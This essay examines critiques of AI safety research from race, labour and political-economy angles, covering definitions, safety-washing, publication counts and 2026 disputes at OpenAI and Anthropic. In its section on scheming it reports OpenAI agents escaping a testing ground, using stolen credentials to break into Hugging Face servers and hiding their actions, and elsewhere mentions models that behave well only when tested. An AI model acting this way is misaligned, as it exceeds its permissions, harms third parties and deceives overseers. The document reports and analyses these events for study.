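# Who AI safety research serves: critiques from race, labour and political economy

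## What AI safety covers and what its critics dispute

AI safety is the field of research that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing harm. Its researchers work in universities, non-profit organisations, government institutes and the companies that build AI models, and they commonly present their work as protecting humanity as a whole. Some critics dispute this, arguing that safety research mainly protects AI companies' products and reputations and does little about a real catastrophe. Others argue that safety researchers focus so much on catastrophe that they neglect racial discrimination, workers and the growing power of a few firms. Both criticisms depend on what "AI safety" means, and people use the term in at least two ways.

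### The work and where it came from

Alignment research tries to make an AI system pursue the aims that people intend for it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that these can be the aims of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so calling a system aligned does not specify whose aims it pursues. Interpretability research examines the calculations a model makes between input and output to find out why it gave a particular answer. In red-teaming, testers pose as malicious users and try to make a model misbehave before real malicious users do. Dangerous-capability testing measures whether a model could help someone do serious damage, for example by giving instructions for making a toxic chemical.

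The phrase "AI safety" once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the present field instead to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that worry into technical tasks. These included preventing reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted, and supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, treated existential risk as a moral priority and heavily influenced the field's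 direction.

AI ethics also took shape as a field from the mid-2010s, but it focused on systems already in use, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026). *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) points to early studies of face-analysis software with unequal error rates and of a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. Ethics researchers tend to take a sociotechnical view, in which harm comes from a system together with the people and institutions that use it. Researchers in each field mostly write papers with others in the same field, and the two fields diagnose failure differently. Roytburg and Miller observe that a safety researcher often looks for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher looks for a historical inequality that the system has absorbed and repeats at scale. The distinction has since become a little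 less clear. Bo and colleagues describe safety researchers responding to criticism by taking up governance and the study of whole systems.

### Two definitions

Axios wrote in *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) that "Everyone says they support 'AI safety'", but the term's meaning depends on the speaker. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a wide meaning and a narrow one. Under the wide meaning, which they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems, whatever the harm's size or date. This includes work on biased algorithms and lost privacy as well as work on an AI takeover. The narrow meaning, which they call the Catastrophic Conception, confines the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems,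 which is harm on a very large scale such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would probably accept the wide definition if asked, and then go on working by the narrow one. Their evidence comes from definitions, mission statements and introductions to the field. For example, the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, states that its main reason for existing is that misaligned powerful AIs may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Because this evidence is a selection of quotations and not a survey, it shows that the narrow use is common but not how common.

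The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, has a similar gap between its definition of safety and its scope. Its glossary defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm, through malicious misuse or malfunction, and sets no minimum size of harm. The 2026 edition, though, narrows its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. That scope excludes bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had addressed, but still includes jobs and human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed it to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel.

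Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field should adopt the wide definition. They say it better explains what unites the field, because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, using methods that largely don't depend on the kind of harm. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. They also expect the field to prevent more harm if it ranks projects purely by the harm they prevent than if it rules some out in advance. They argue that the narrow definition favours people who already believe in it, since two teams can run much the same experiment on a current model, but only the team that adds a claim about future systems can call its work safety research. Their final concern is safety-washing, in which a company presents itself as more devoted to safety than it is, for example by talking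 at length about distant catastrophe while resisting effective regulation now.

One objection to widening the field is that catastrophe, which has the highest stakes, would lose priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophe would not automatically come first, but would if it prevented the most harm. That seems right, but it does not settle the disagreement. Somebody still has to compare an uncertain chance of an enormous loss with a smaller loss that is already happening, and no definition of the field provides a way to do that. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophe will not come out ahead. But a reader who thinks extinction is likely could accept their whole definition and keep the old priorities.

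### A hiring tool under each definition

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him for those reasons (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). The claim of bias remains unproven, but in June 2026 a federal judge allowed claims under California law to go ahead (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case. In November Workday asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company calling itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that there is no evidence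 its AI scored the people in the age-discrimination group.

If Mobley is right, research that found and removed the bias would be AI safety research on the wide definition, and a safety field that ignored hiring tools would be neglecting part of its job. On the narrow definition, a safety researcher could say in good faith that discrimination is a subject for ethics researchers, because nobody dies or loses control of the system. Whether the charge of neglect holds therefore depends partly on which definition people chose before they looked at any evidence.

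Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have built the narrow choice into their rules. They publish frameworks that state which dangerous abilities in a model oblige them to act. Silva and Oduro observe that these frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no trigger for discrimination, so under them a model that systematically disadvantaged Black job applicants would not oblige its developer to act. The two exceptions Silva and Oduro discuss are Nvidia's framework, which lists "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. So a company can include discrimination in its framework. A defender of the usual frameworks could answer that discrimination law already applies to hiring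 software, as Mobley's suit illustrates, while a lawsuit after the fact would do little about an engineered pandemic.

The definition also affects what a count of papers will find. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched academic databases for AI papers using terms built on "safe", "robust" and "align", and ended up with 383. The largest group dealt with models that fail on noisy or unusual data, which is an ordinary engineering problem. The search left out online forums where many researchers worried about catastrophe publish, which tilts the result towards such ordinary problems. Silva and Oduro sorted conference papers from 2020 to 2025. They defined safety as work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and they put discrimination under ethics. They call these definitions their "main design decision". A study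 mainly about a biased hiring tool would therefore count as ethics, and some of any difference between the safety and ethics papers comes from the sorting.

### Three senses of "serve"

A definition of safety determines whose harm counts. Asking whom the research serves can mean asking whose harm it considers, who gains from its results, or who funds it and decides what gets done.

The people who fund safety research, the people who benefit from it and the people who suffer the harms it studies are not always the same. A company might pay its own staff to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, which could harm anyone. If the work succeeds, the public gains and the company avoids a scandal, but the company alone paid for the task and chose it. The claim that this research serves the company is right about the money, half right about the gains and wrong about the harm. A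 publicly funded university group that studied only extinction would take no company money, but many critics would still say it studies the wrong harm. A hiring-software firm might pay an auditor to find and fix bias against Black applicants. The firm would provide the money and get much of the benefit, but the harm falls on people whom critics describe as neglected.

Paper counts are evidence of whose harm researchers study, and funding records are evidence of who pays, so neither can replace the other. Widening the definition of safety has the same limit, because a safety field could study every harm on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's list and still leave all the decisions to a handful of companies. They grant that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction.

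### Who the critics are

Some of the harshest critics share the field's central fear. Kaste (2025), reporting for NPR, described "AI Doomers" who want development to slow down. One of them is Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He warns that little time remains to prevent an AI more capable than people from killing everyone. These critics believe the advances behind ChatGPT have made alignment harder to work out. If they are right, research that makes current chatbots more polite does very little to reduce the main danger.

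Many ethics researchers say that attention to catastrophe diverts money and talent from helping people whom AI is already harming. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers complain in turn that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

Critics who worry about work and wages do not clearly belong to either side. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that the field should address labour as well as catastrophe. It uses an existing distinction between decisive risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, and accumulative risks, in which smaller harms build up. On this view, a decline in shared prosperity could polarise and destabilise a society until the result is catastrophic. If so, some economic harm counts as catastrophic risk, even under the narrow definition.

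Other critics object mainly to concentrated power. In the Noema magazine essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) attacks technology "prophets" who call godlike AI inevitable and cast themselves as the only people able to keep humanity safe from it. Jasmine Sun, who follows the AI factions, described a wider public version of this objection in a June 2026 interview with Qureshi. She said "AI populists" see AI as a way for corporate elites to gather power at everyone else's expense, and have mostly fought data centres. The objection also comes from the right, and The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes conservatives, including Senator Josh Hawley, who fear worker displacement and a tiny, unaccountable elite. Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Steve Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren took the same side on an AI bill.

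People who distrust the big AI companies, and even agree that safety research serves them, can still want opposite things done about it. Fortune (2023) quoted the investor Marc Andreessen warning that regulation could create a "cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors", a warning many critics on the left would endorse. But Andreessen wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible and reject what he called "niche morality", while Soares wants people to stop building it.

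### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

Several of these critics base their arguments on where concerns about AI safety come from. O'Sullivan objects partly to who is giving the warning. Silva and Oduro hold that the field's neglect of anti-Blackness, racism directed at Black people, follows from its intellectual roots. Arguments of this kind are easy to misuse, because a belief's origin does not show it to be false, a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. For example, whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen depends on the model, not on who paid for the test or which movement worried about it first. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023), an early overview of the debate, attributes the same motive to all three factions in its title, but that motive would not make any of their positions false.

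The source of a claim does affect how much to trust it. A reader who cannot rerun a company's test has good reason to give less weight to the result the company reports. That is a reason to want an independent test, but it isn't evidence that the result is false.

A field's origins best explain which questions its researchers have not asked. People's training, funders and fears all affect which questions they choose to study, so the whole body of work could be lopsided even if every published result were correct, and checking the papers one at a time would never reveal it. Bo and colleagues found a similar imbalance in methods when they surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Respondents agreed that studying people directly, through interviews or experiments, produces valuable evidence, but technical researchers tended to value it less and to work across disciplines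 less. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric". Harms that people can describe in an interview but that no benchmark measures may never be recorded. The interviewees were probably keener than most on research with people, so the interviews are better evidence that an obstacle to such research exists than of how widespread it is.

Critics who attribute a gap in AI safety research to the field's origins first need to show that the gap exists. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* leaves bias out of its scope, but that proves little about AI research as a whole if other bodies cover it. Critics also need to show that the field's origins explain the gap better than more ordinary causes, such as a division of labour or a lack of data. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) counts financial interests among the causes of the split between safety and ethics, but rejects the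 idea that they are the only one. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) warn against attributing malign intent to the founders of AI safety, and equally against dismissing ethics researchers as deniers of what AI can do.

The same caution applies to anyone who maps the factions. Justen discloses that his employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which he calls a major player in the story. The funding is a reason to check which camps his guide leaves out, though it doesn't make the guide wrong.

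## Whether safety research protects products and reputations

Brand risk is the chance that a model's behaviour embarrasses its maker or drives away customers. Companies reduce it through product safety, which means making a released model behave well enough that people keep using it and the company avoids lawsuits. Product safety also protects users, for example by stopping a chatbot from encouraging a teenager to self-harm. Catastrophic safety is work to prevent catastrophes, such as a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help. Critics who say that safety research serves AI companies usually mean that researchers do a lot of product safety and describe it, or let their employers describe it, as catastrophic safety.

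### Four tasks

Suppose a company trains its chatbot not to produce slurs. If the training fails, screenshots spread within hours and business customers look for another supplier, so the loss is quick and easy to trace. If it succeeds, it does almost nothing directly to prevent catastrophe, since a model that avoids slurs can still help somebody make a weapon. But it does spare the people the slurs would insult, so many ethics researchers would object to calling it mere brand protection.

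A company has a strong commercial reason to make its chatbot refuse to help with weapons, because it could face lawsuits and new regulation if the chatbot helped someone carry out a chemical attack. Refusal also lowers catastrophic risk, but only if the model could have given help that the attacker couldn't easily get elsewhere. A weak model that repeats a textbook paragraph about nerve agents embarrasses its maker but doesn't make an attack much more likely.

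A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Users attempt jailbreaks constantly, often for something as mild as an explicit story, and companies get bad publicity when the attempts succeed. How much resistance to jailbreaks helps prevent catastrophe depends on what the model can do once its refusals fail. Some people worried about extinction complain that companies with minor models treat any jailbreak as an emergency, and that the companies' staff then stop taking safety seriously. But even mild jailbreaks are a useful warning, because if users can get an explicit story out of one model, somebody may well get a pathogen recipe out of a later one in a similar way. Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't help much with open-weight models, because anyone can download those and retrain them until the refusals disappear.

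Detecting a model that hides its aims has much less commercial value. Such a model behaves well under observation while pursuing some other goal, so it could be a good product for years. The company loses nothing by missing the problem until the model acts on its hidden aims, and finding the problem could be expensive because the company might have to delay a release. Yet if hidden aims in a very capable model could realistically lead to losing control of it, detecting them matters more than succeeding at the other tasks.

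Commercial pressure to do safety work seems strongest where failures are quick, public and easy to trace to one company, and weakest where they stay invisible until they are enormous. The critics' charge that safety research protects products and reputations is therefore plausible for some kinds of work. Other work is harder to classify, because training a model to refuse help with weapons or resist jailbreaks can be mostly product safety for one model and catastrophic safety for a more capable one.

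### The argument that effort goes to the wrong work

The full argument is that AI companies favour safety work that helps them sell products, that this work does little to prevent a catastrophe, and that much of the field's effort is therefore misdirected.

*Beware safety-washing*, a January 2023 post on a forum for effective altruists, compares AI companies to firms that exaggerate how green they are. The word "greenwashing" goes back to hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment and saved money on laundry. An AI company could do something similar by picking whichever approach to safety suits it, or by using the word "safety" for a model that is merely unbiased and inoffensive. It could also set up a safety team, show it to journalists and give it little power. According to the post, people who want to reduce the danger may then go to work for a company that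 increases it, and a company that already gets credit for safety has less reason to earn it. Lawmakers may also be more willing to listen to a company with a reputation for safety.

A reader replied that anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. Accusations of safety-washing could therefore be used against people who prefer different methods. The same reader described a researcher who finds the arguments that AI could cause extinction flimsy and works on harms from existing systems. That researcher could truthfully claim to be making AI safer but could still be accused of safety-washing.

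The post's author accepted the worry and distinguished between motives. A team might reduce sexist output as practice for harder problems, because sexism matters in itself, or because sexism is easier to fix than the dangers people are asking about. The author counted the work as safety-washing only if the team picks the easy problem and lets people think it has tackled the hard one. But the experiments would look much the same to an outsider whatever the motive. The post suggests outside certification as one remedy. Another reader, who had studied the Fair Trade movement, warned that large companies' involvement in it seemed to have weakened standards and increased the number of weak certificates.

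Harding and Kirk-Giannini used "safety-washing" to mean nearly the opposite, when a company dwells on distant catastrophe while resisting regulation now. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the same tactic, in which company leaders warn that powerful models could be catastrophic, then reassure the public that they are the right people to build them and must do it quickly. A company could do both, but evidence of one isn't evidence of the other. For example, heavy advertising of a slur filter doesn't show whether the chief executive's warnings about extinction are sincere.

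In a 2026 version of the argument, the researchers' own reasoning is more to blame. They begin with the belief that extinction is the most important problem, conclude that alignment is the most important work, and then align current models because those are the models they have. Each step looks reasonable, but they end up running the evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring that a company would have to pay for anyway before shipping a product. On this view the work is useful, and the mistake is for charities to fund it as if nobody else would. Charitable funding could even backfire. If charities that feared rogue cars in future paid engineers to make today's self-driving cars safer, the main effect would probably be more self-driving cars, sooner. A better-aligned chatbot likewise sells more, and the revenue helps pay for a more powerful one.

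Proponents of this version of the argument also say that experiments on scheming in current models prove little, because the models are too inconsistent to sustain a deception and just reason through whatever scenario the experimenter gives them. Events later in 2026 count against that. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked into companies, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes how a swarm of agents escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into the company's servers to find information they needed for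 a task.

The agents may have had no aim beyond finishing the task, but they acted well outside the test people had set for them. The episode was also an ordinary commercial embarrassment for OpenAI, which now has a stronger business reason to catch such behaviour.

Money that a company spends on resisting jailbreaks might otherwise have gone to a new product feature rather than to research on models' hidden aims, so the company's preference for jailbreak research does not by itself show that the field is misdirecting effort. That criticism is more convincing against a charity, which could have funded either kind of research.

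### Whether product methods carry over

Defenders of this work mostly dispute the claim that it does little against catastrophe. In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Casper finds it very hard to imagine today's AI applications going well without people developing tools they could later adapt to higher stakes. For example, engineers have to make self-driving cars reliable and able to handle unfamiliar situations, and designers of good recommender systems have to work out what people truly want, which can differ from what they seem to want. Casper also expects rules on discriminatory AI to establish definitions of harm and methods of recourse, and to create a bureaucracy that could later delay the release of a dangerous system.

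Companies have also used methods from safety research in their products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers worried about long-term risk helped to develop the technique, and companies then used it to make chatbots helpful and inoffensive. A critic could fairly say that alignment research has so far done more to improve products than to prevent catastrophe, though a defender could reply that the same technique teaches a model to refuse to explain how to make a deadly pathogen.

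Carry-over seems most likely where a small failure and a large one have the same cause. It's less likely for a model that can tell when researchers are testing it, because the model might behave well only during the test. Models have begun to recognise tests. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions that Balesni was among the first people to notice. Product testing gives companies plenty of practice at finding failures that users complain about, but much less at finding failures that a model conceals.

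Casper was replying to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, Christiano (2022) takes alignment to mean following the designer's aims, and cares about it mainly because he puts the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 10–20%. He agrees that current models are useful for testing alignment methods, but worries that companies will use those methods to make "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems" and present them as the great success of alignment, so that people who find the systems annoying turn against the research. A reader gave the example of Stability AI, which had retrained one of its image generation models on data without explicit images. The backlash seemed to push users towards training their own models.

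Christiano argues that if researchers solve alignment, developers will be able to choose whether their models write sexual content or discuss politics, customers will choose among the models, and regulators will set limits. As an alignment researcher, he takes no side in those decisions. He pushes only for developers not to deploy a system with a significant risk of killing everyone. He could therefore agree with the critics that a bland chatbot is a poor defence against extinction and still think the research behind it is worth doing.

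Another reader questioned whether the research is so neutral, arguing that if only a few large companies can afford to build leading models, a method for making AI do what its designer wants could give those companies unprecedented power. Christiano answered that he expects competition to limit their profits, and that people who dislike the effects of AI should oppose its harmful uses or its development rather than hope that nobody can control it. His answer relies on customers and regulators having a real choice. If they don't have one, alignment research could both reduce the risk of extinction and serve the companies.

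### What companies publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, tried to measure what AI companies study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Searching titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "alignment" and "trust" roughly halved the collection. They then used an OpenAI language model to classify the remaining papers by whether they concerned safety or reliability, which left 1,178 papers, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. They also used a language model to assign each of these to exactly one of eight categories, based on its title and abstract.

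Companies increasingly concentrated their research on alignment and testing before a model's release, and paid less attention to bias. Strauss and colleagues write in their summary that ethics and bias research "now only receives attention from academic researchers". Their detailed results support a slightly weaker claim, that such research is far more prominent in universities. They also assigned each paper to only one category, which may hide some company work on bias. Strauss and colleagues observe that companies increasingly treat bias as a feature of a model's personality to address before release, and a paper on that could easily be classified as alignment.

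The alignment category is a bigger obstacle to settling the argument about brand risk with these numbers. It covers work on making models "functional, helpful, and harmless" as well as work on deception and power-seeking. A paper about politer chatbots and a paper about models that scheme against their developers would both go into it. The growth of alignment research is therefore consistent both with companies protecting their products and with companies worrying about catastrophe.

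Strauss and colleagues attribute the neglect of products in use partly to commercial incentives and partly to a philosophy of existential risk that treats the model itself as the danger. Their complaint is almost the reverse of the one in *Beware safety-washing*, because they want companies to publish much more about the everyday harms of their products.

Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on high-stakes uses and risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and factual errors. Only 4% of company papers (67 of 1,527) touched on any of these, compared with 6% of university papers (217 of 3,578). These are shares of all the generative-AI papers, not just the safety papers. The totals are smaller than the original collection because the researchers divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. A search using a group of terms that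 included hiring and recruiting, the subject of Mobley's case against Workday, found 5 company papers and 16 university papers. No paper in the sample dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, even though the chatbot company Character.ai already faced lawsuits over teenagers who had formed such relationships.

The true shares are probably higher, because the search was narrow. Its medical terms covered only hospitals, health insurance and clinicians, so it would have missed a paper about diagnosing patients that used none of those words. The comparison between companies and universities is more informative, and the gap is small, at two percentage points. University researchers have no chatbot to protect, yet they neglected these subjects almost as much, so commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. Access to data probably matters as well, because outside researchers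 can rarely see companies' records of how people use their models.

Some of the detail does fit a commercial explanation. Companies produced 8 papers on misinformation, while universities produced 53. On factual errors, hallucinations and coding mistakes, which paying customers notice straight away, companies produced 24 papers and universities 28, which made these problems about twice as large a share of companies' output as of universities'. But companies also devoted more of their research to safety and reliability overall, at 16% of papers against 12% for universities. On these figures, companies favour different safety topics from universities rather than neglecting safety in general.

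### Safety papers at three conferences

Conference papers cover far more researchers. Three major machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety, based on the title and abstract of every paper. The definition was fairly narrow, centred on advanced models and misalignment, and ethics and fairness had a separate class. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 count does not yet include NeurIPS. The table shows the six largest subfields and four smaller ones closely related to catastrophe.

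| Subfield | Papers | What researchers do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 657 | Examine the calculations inside a model |
| Alignment training | 457 | Train models to pursue intended aims |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Help models withstand inputs designed to fool them |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Attack models to find their failures |
| Safeguards | 199 | Build filters and other protections against misuse |
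| Scalable oversight | 164 | Supervise work that people cannot fully check |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 55 | Measure whether a model could help cause serious damage |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Study models that hide their aims |
| Control | 9 | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do |
| Biological risk | 3 | Study help with pathogens and similar dangers |

A company needs alignment training, adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards to sell a chatbot, and these make up 53% of the safety papers. The four small subfields at the bottom of the table make up about 4%. These figures give the critics some support. So does the finding by Silva and Oduro, who sorted conference papers themselves, that only 28 of 2,182 safety papers address the gravest risks directly. The categories are rough, though. Interpretability, for example, could help both to expose a model's hidden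 aims and to fix a company's unreliable product.

Companies did not write most of these papers. Google DeepMind appears on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, together at most about a tenth of the total, although the search probably missed some affiliations. If other researchers also favour problems that matter for products, the companies' profits can't be the direct reason. A more ordinary reason is that researchers can't observe a future catastrophe, so they run experiments on current models and mention the catastrophe in the introduction. This can mislead readers unintentionally. Companies may still influence the research indirectly, because they build the models that everyone else studies.

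Conference counts, like Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's database search, miss what researchers post on forums, possibly including much of the work most directly relevant to catastrophe. They also miss research that companies publish only on their own websites. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open database of research, and had to collect them from the company's site. Speed is one reason to publish outside conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world".

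Few conference papers on a subject can therefore mean that few people work on it or that they publish elsewhere, so nine papers on control in eight years is a poor guide to how many researchers study it. Work published outside conferences, though, often gets no formal review from people outside the author's circle.

### Review before publication

Around 2022, as DeepMind and OpenAI turned more of their work into products, they tightened control over what staff could publish, according to Transformer. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity for fear of professional retaliation, recalled an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than whether it was correct.

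The former employee said this affected which projects people chose, because nobody wants to put months into something the company may not let them publish. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. If that is accurate, people who rely on the company's published papers will get an overly optimistic picture of AI.

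These are anonymous recollections from one company, so they can't show how often review changes or blocks a paper. Some restrictions also serve purposes other than protecting a reputation. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they suggest that the company may have been keeping findings from competitors. Jacob Hilton, who studied reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he thought this would be harder now.

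Review also weakens the evidence from paper counts, because Strauss and colleagues counted what companies released, which may differ from what their staff studied. Company researchers may have lost interest in bias, or they may still study it internally while lawyers worry that published results could be used against the company in a discrimination suit. Outsiders learn less in both cases, but critics who say company researchers don't care about bias would be right only if those researchers had stopped working on it.

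### Dismissals and resignations in 2026

Company researchers sometimes speak against their employers' interests, and several did so publicly in 2026. In July, more than a thousand staff members of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, NPR reported.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, quotes his statement that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge quantity of data, so his resignation is weak evidence of how companies treat their safety teams. The response of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is more relevant. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling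 with our lives*, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. That would be an odd reply if his job were simply to protect Anthropic's reputation, although a sceptic could say that such candour suits a company that wants to look responsible.

The dispute at OpenAI was more serious. News emerged at the start of October that the company had fired three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

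Each of the three has described the reason OpenAI gave. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported Korbak's account that the company told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. His answer was "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. OpenAI's stated reason for firing Wang was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak and colleagues say in their letter that she had received access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, but IT failed to do so. They say that when she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

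Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also denies that any of them was the source for a press article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Researchers currently watch for hidden aims in a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and the three urged OpenAI not to pursue developments that would make this harder. If a design that is harder to monitor also makes a better product, commercial interest could conflict directly with preventing catastrophe.

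OpenAI rejects their account. In a public statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that each had broken policy more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and would keep working with outside evaluators. It has not said exactly what the three did, and METR declined to comment.

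Nobody outside the company can tell from this who is right. A company can have good grounds for dismissing people who mishandle confidential material, even if their work is admirable, but it can also use a confidentiality rule as an excuse. Korbak and colleagues say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while they worked. If so, the three could have acted in good faith and still have broken a rule as the company now interprets it.

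The case is better evidence about the independence of safety staff than about OpenAI's motives. OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breaches and chose the penalty. Remaining employees don't know which conversations with outsiders could get them fired, so some may talk to outsiders less, even if every dismissal was justified. The letter describes former colleagues as already afraid to speak. That is the judgement of three people with a grievance, but it is plausible. A clear account from OpenAI of what staff may share would help to test it.

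People who fear catastrophe from AI have long disagreed about whether to take safety jobs at AI companies. Some argue that a safety researcher inside a company can watch what the company does, influence the colleagues who build its models and expose wrongdoing that outsiders would never see. Others reply that the role is largely ceremonial and helps the company recruit idealistic people and avoid stricter rules.

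The Hugging Face investigation supports the case for working inside AI companies. In late August, METR published a detailed report about behaviour that embarrassed OpenAI, and in-house staff had helped it get the information. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety staff exist only to protect the brand. But METR described its investigation as brief, and could carry it out only because OpenAI gave it access. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal as a reason to narrow that access.

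## Racial harm and the definition of catastrophe

Even safety researchers who face no pressure from an employer have to decide which harms count as catastrophes. Silva and Oduro argue that people in the field decide this with one kind of person in mind, and so treat harm to Black people as "bias" rather than as a danger to humanity. The idea comes from the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who wrote about slavery, colonialism and the history of science rather than about AI.

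### Wynter's argument about "Man"

Wynter (2003) argues in *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom* that every society has a working description of what a human being is. In medieval Latin Europe the model human was a Christian, and heretics and infidels were his opposite. Renaissance thinkers replaced the Christian with the rational citizen of a state. Europeans treated the Indigenous peoples they were conquering and the Africans they were enslaving as this citizen's opposite, portraying them as irrational and barely human. In the nineteenth century the description became biological, and Europeans put people of Black African descent at the bottom of a supposed scale of racial development.

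By then the ideal human was also an economic type. McKittrick, in *Sylvia Wynter on Being Human as Praxis*, describes him as a breadwinner, a taxpayer and a savvy investor. Wynter calls this Western, middle-class figure "Man". She objects that this conception of the human "overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself", so that people wrongly assume what is good for Man is good for everybody.

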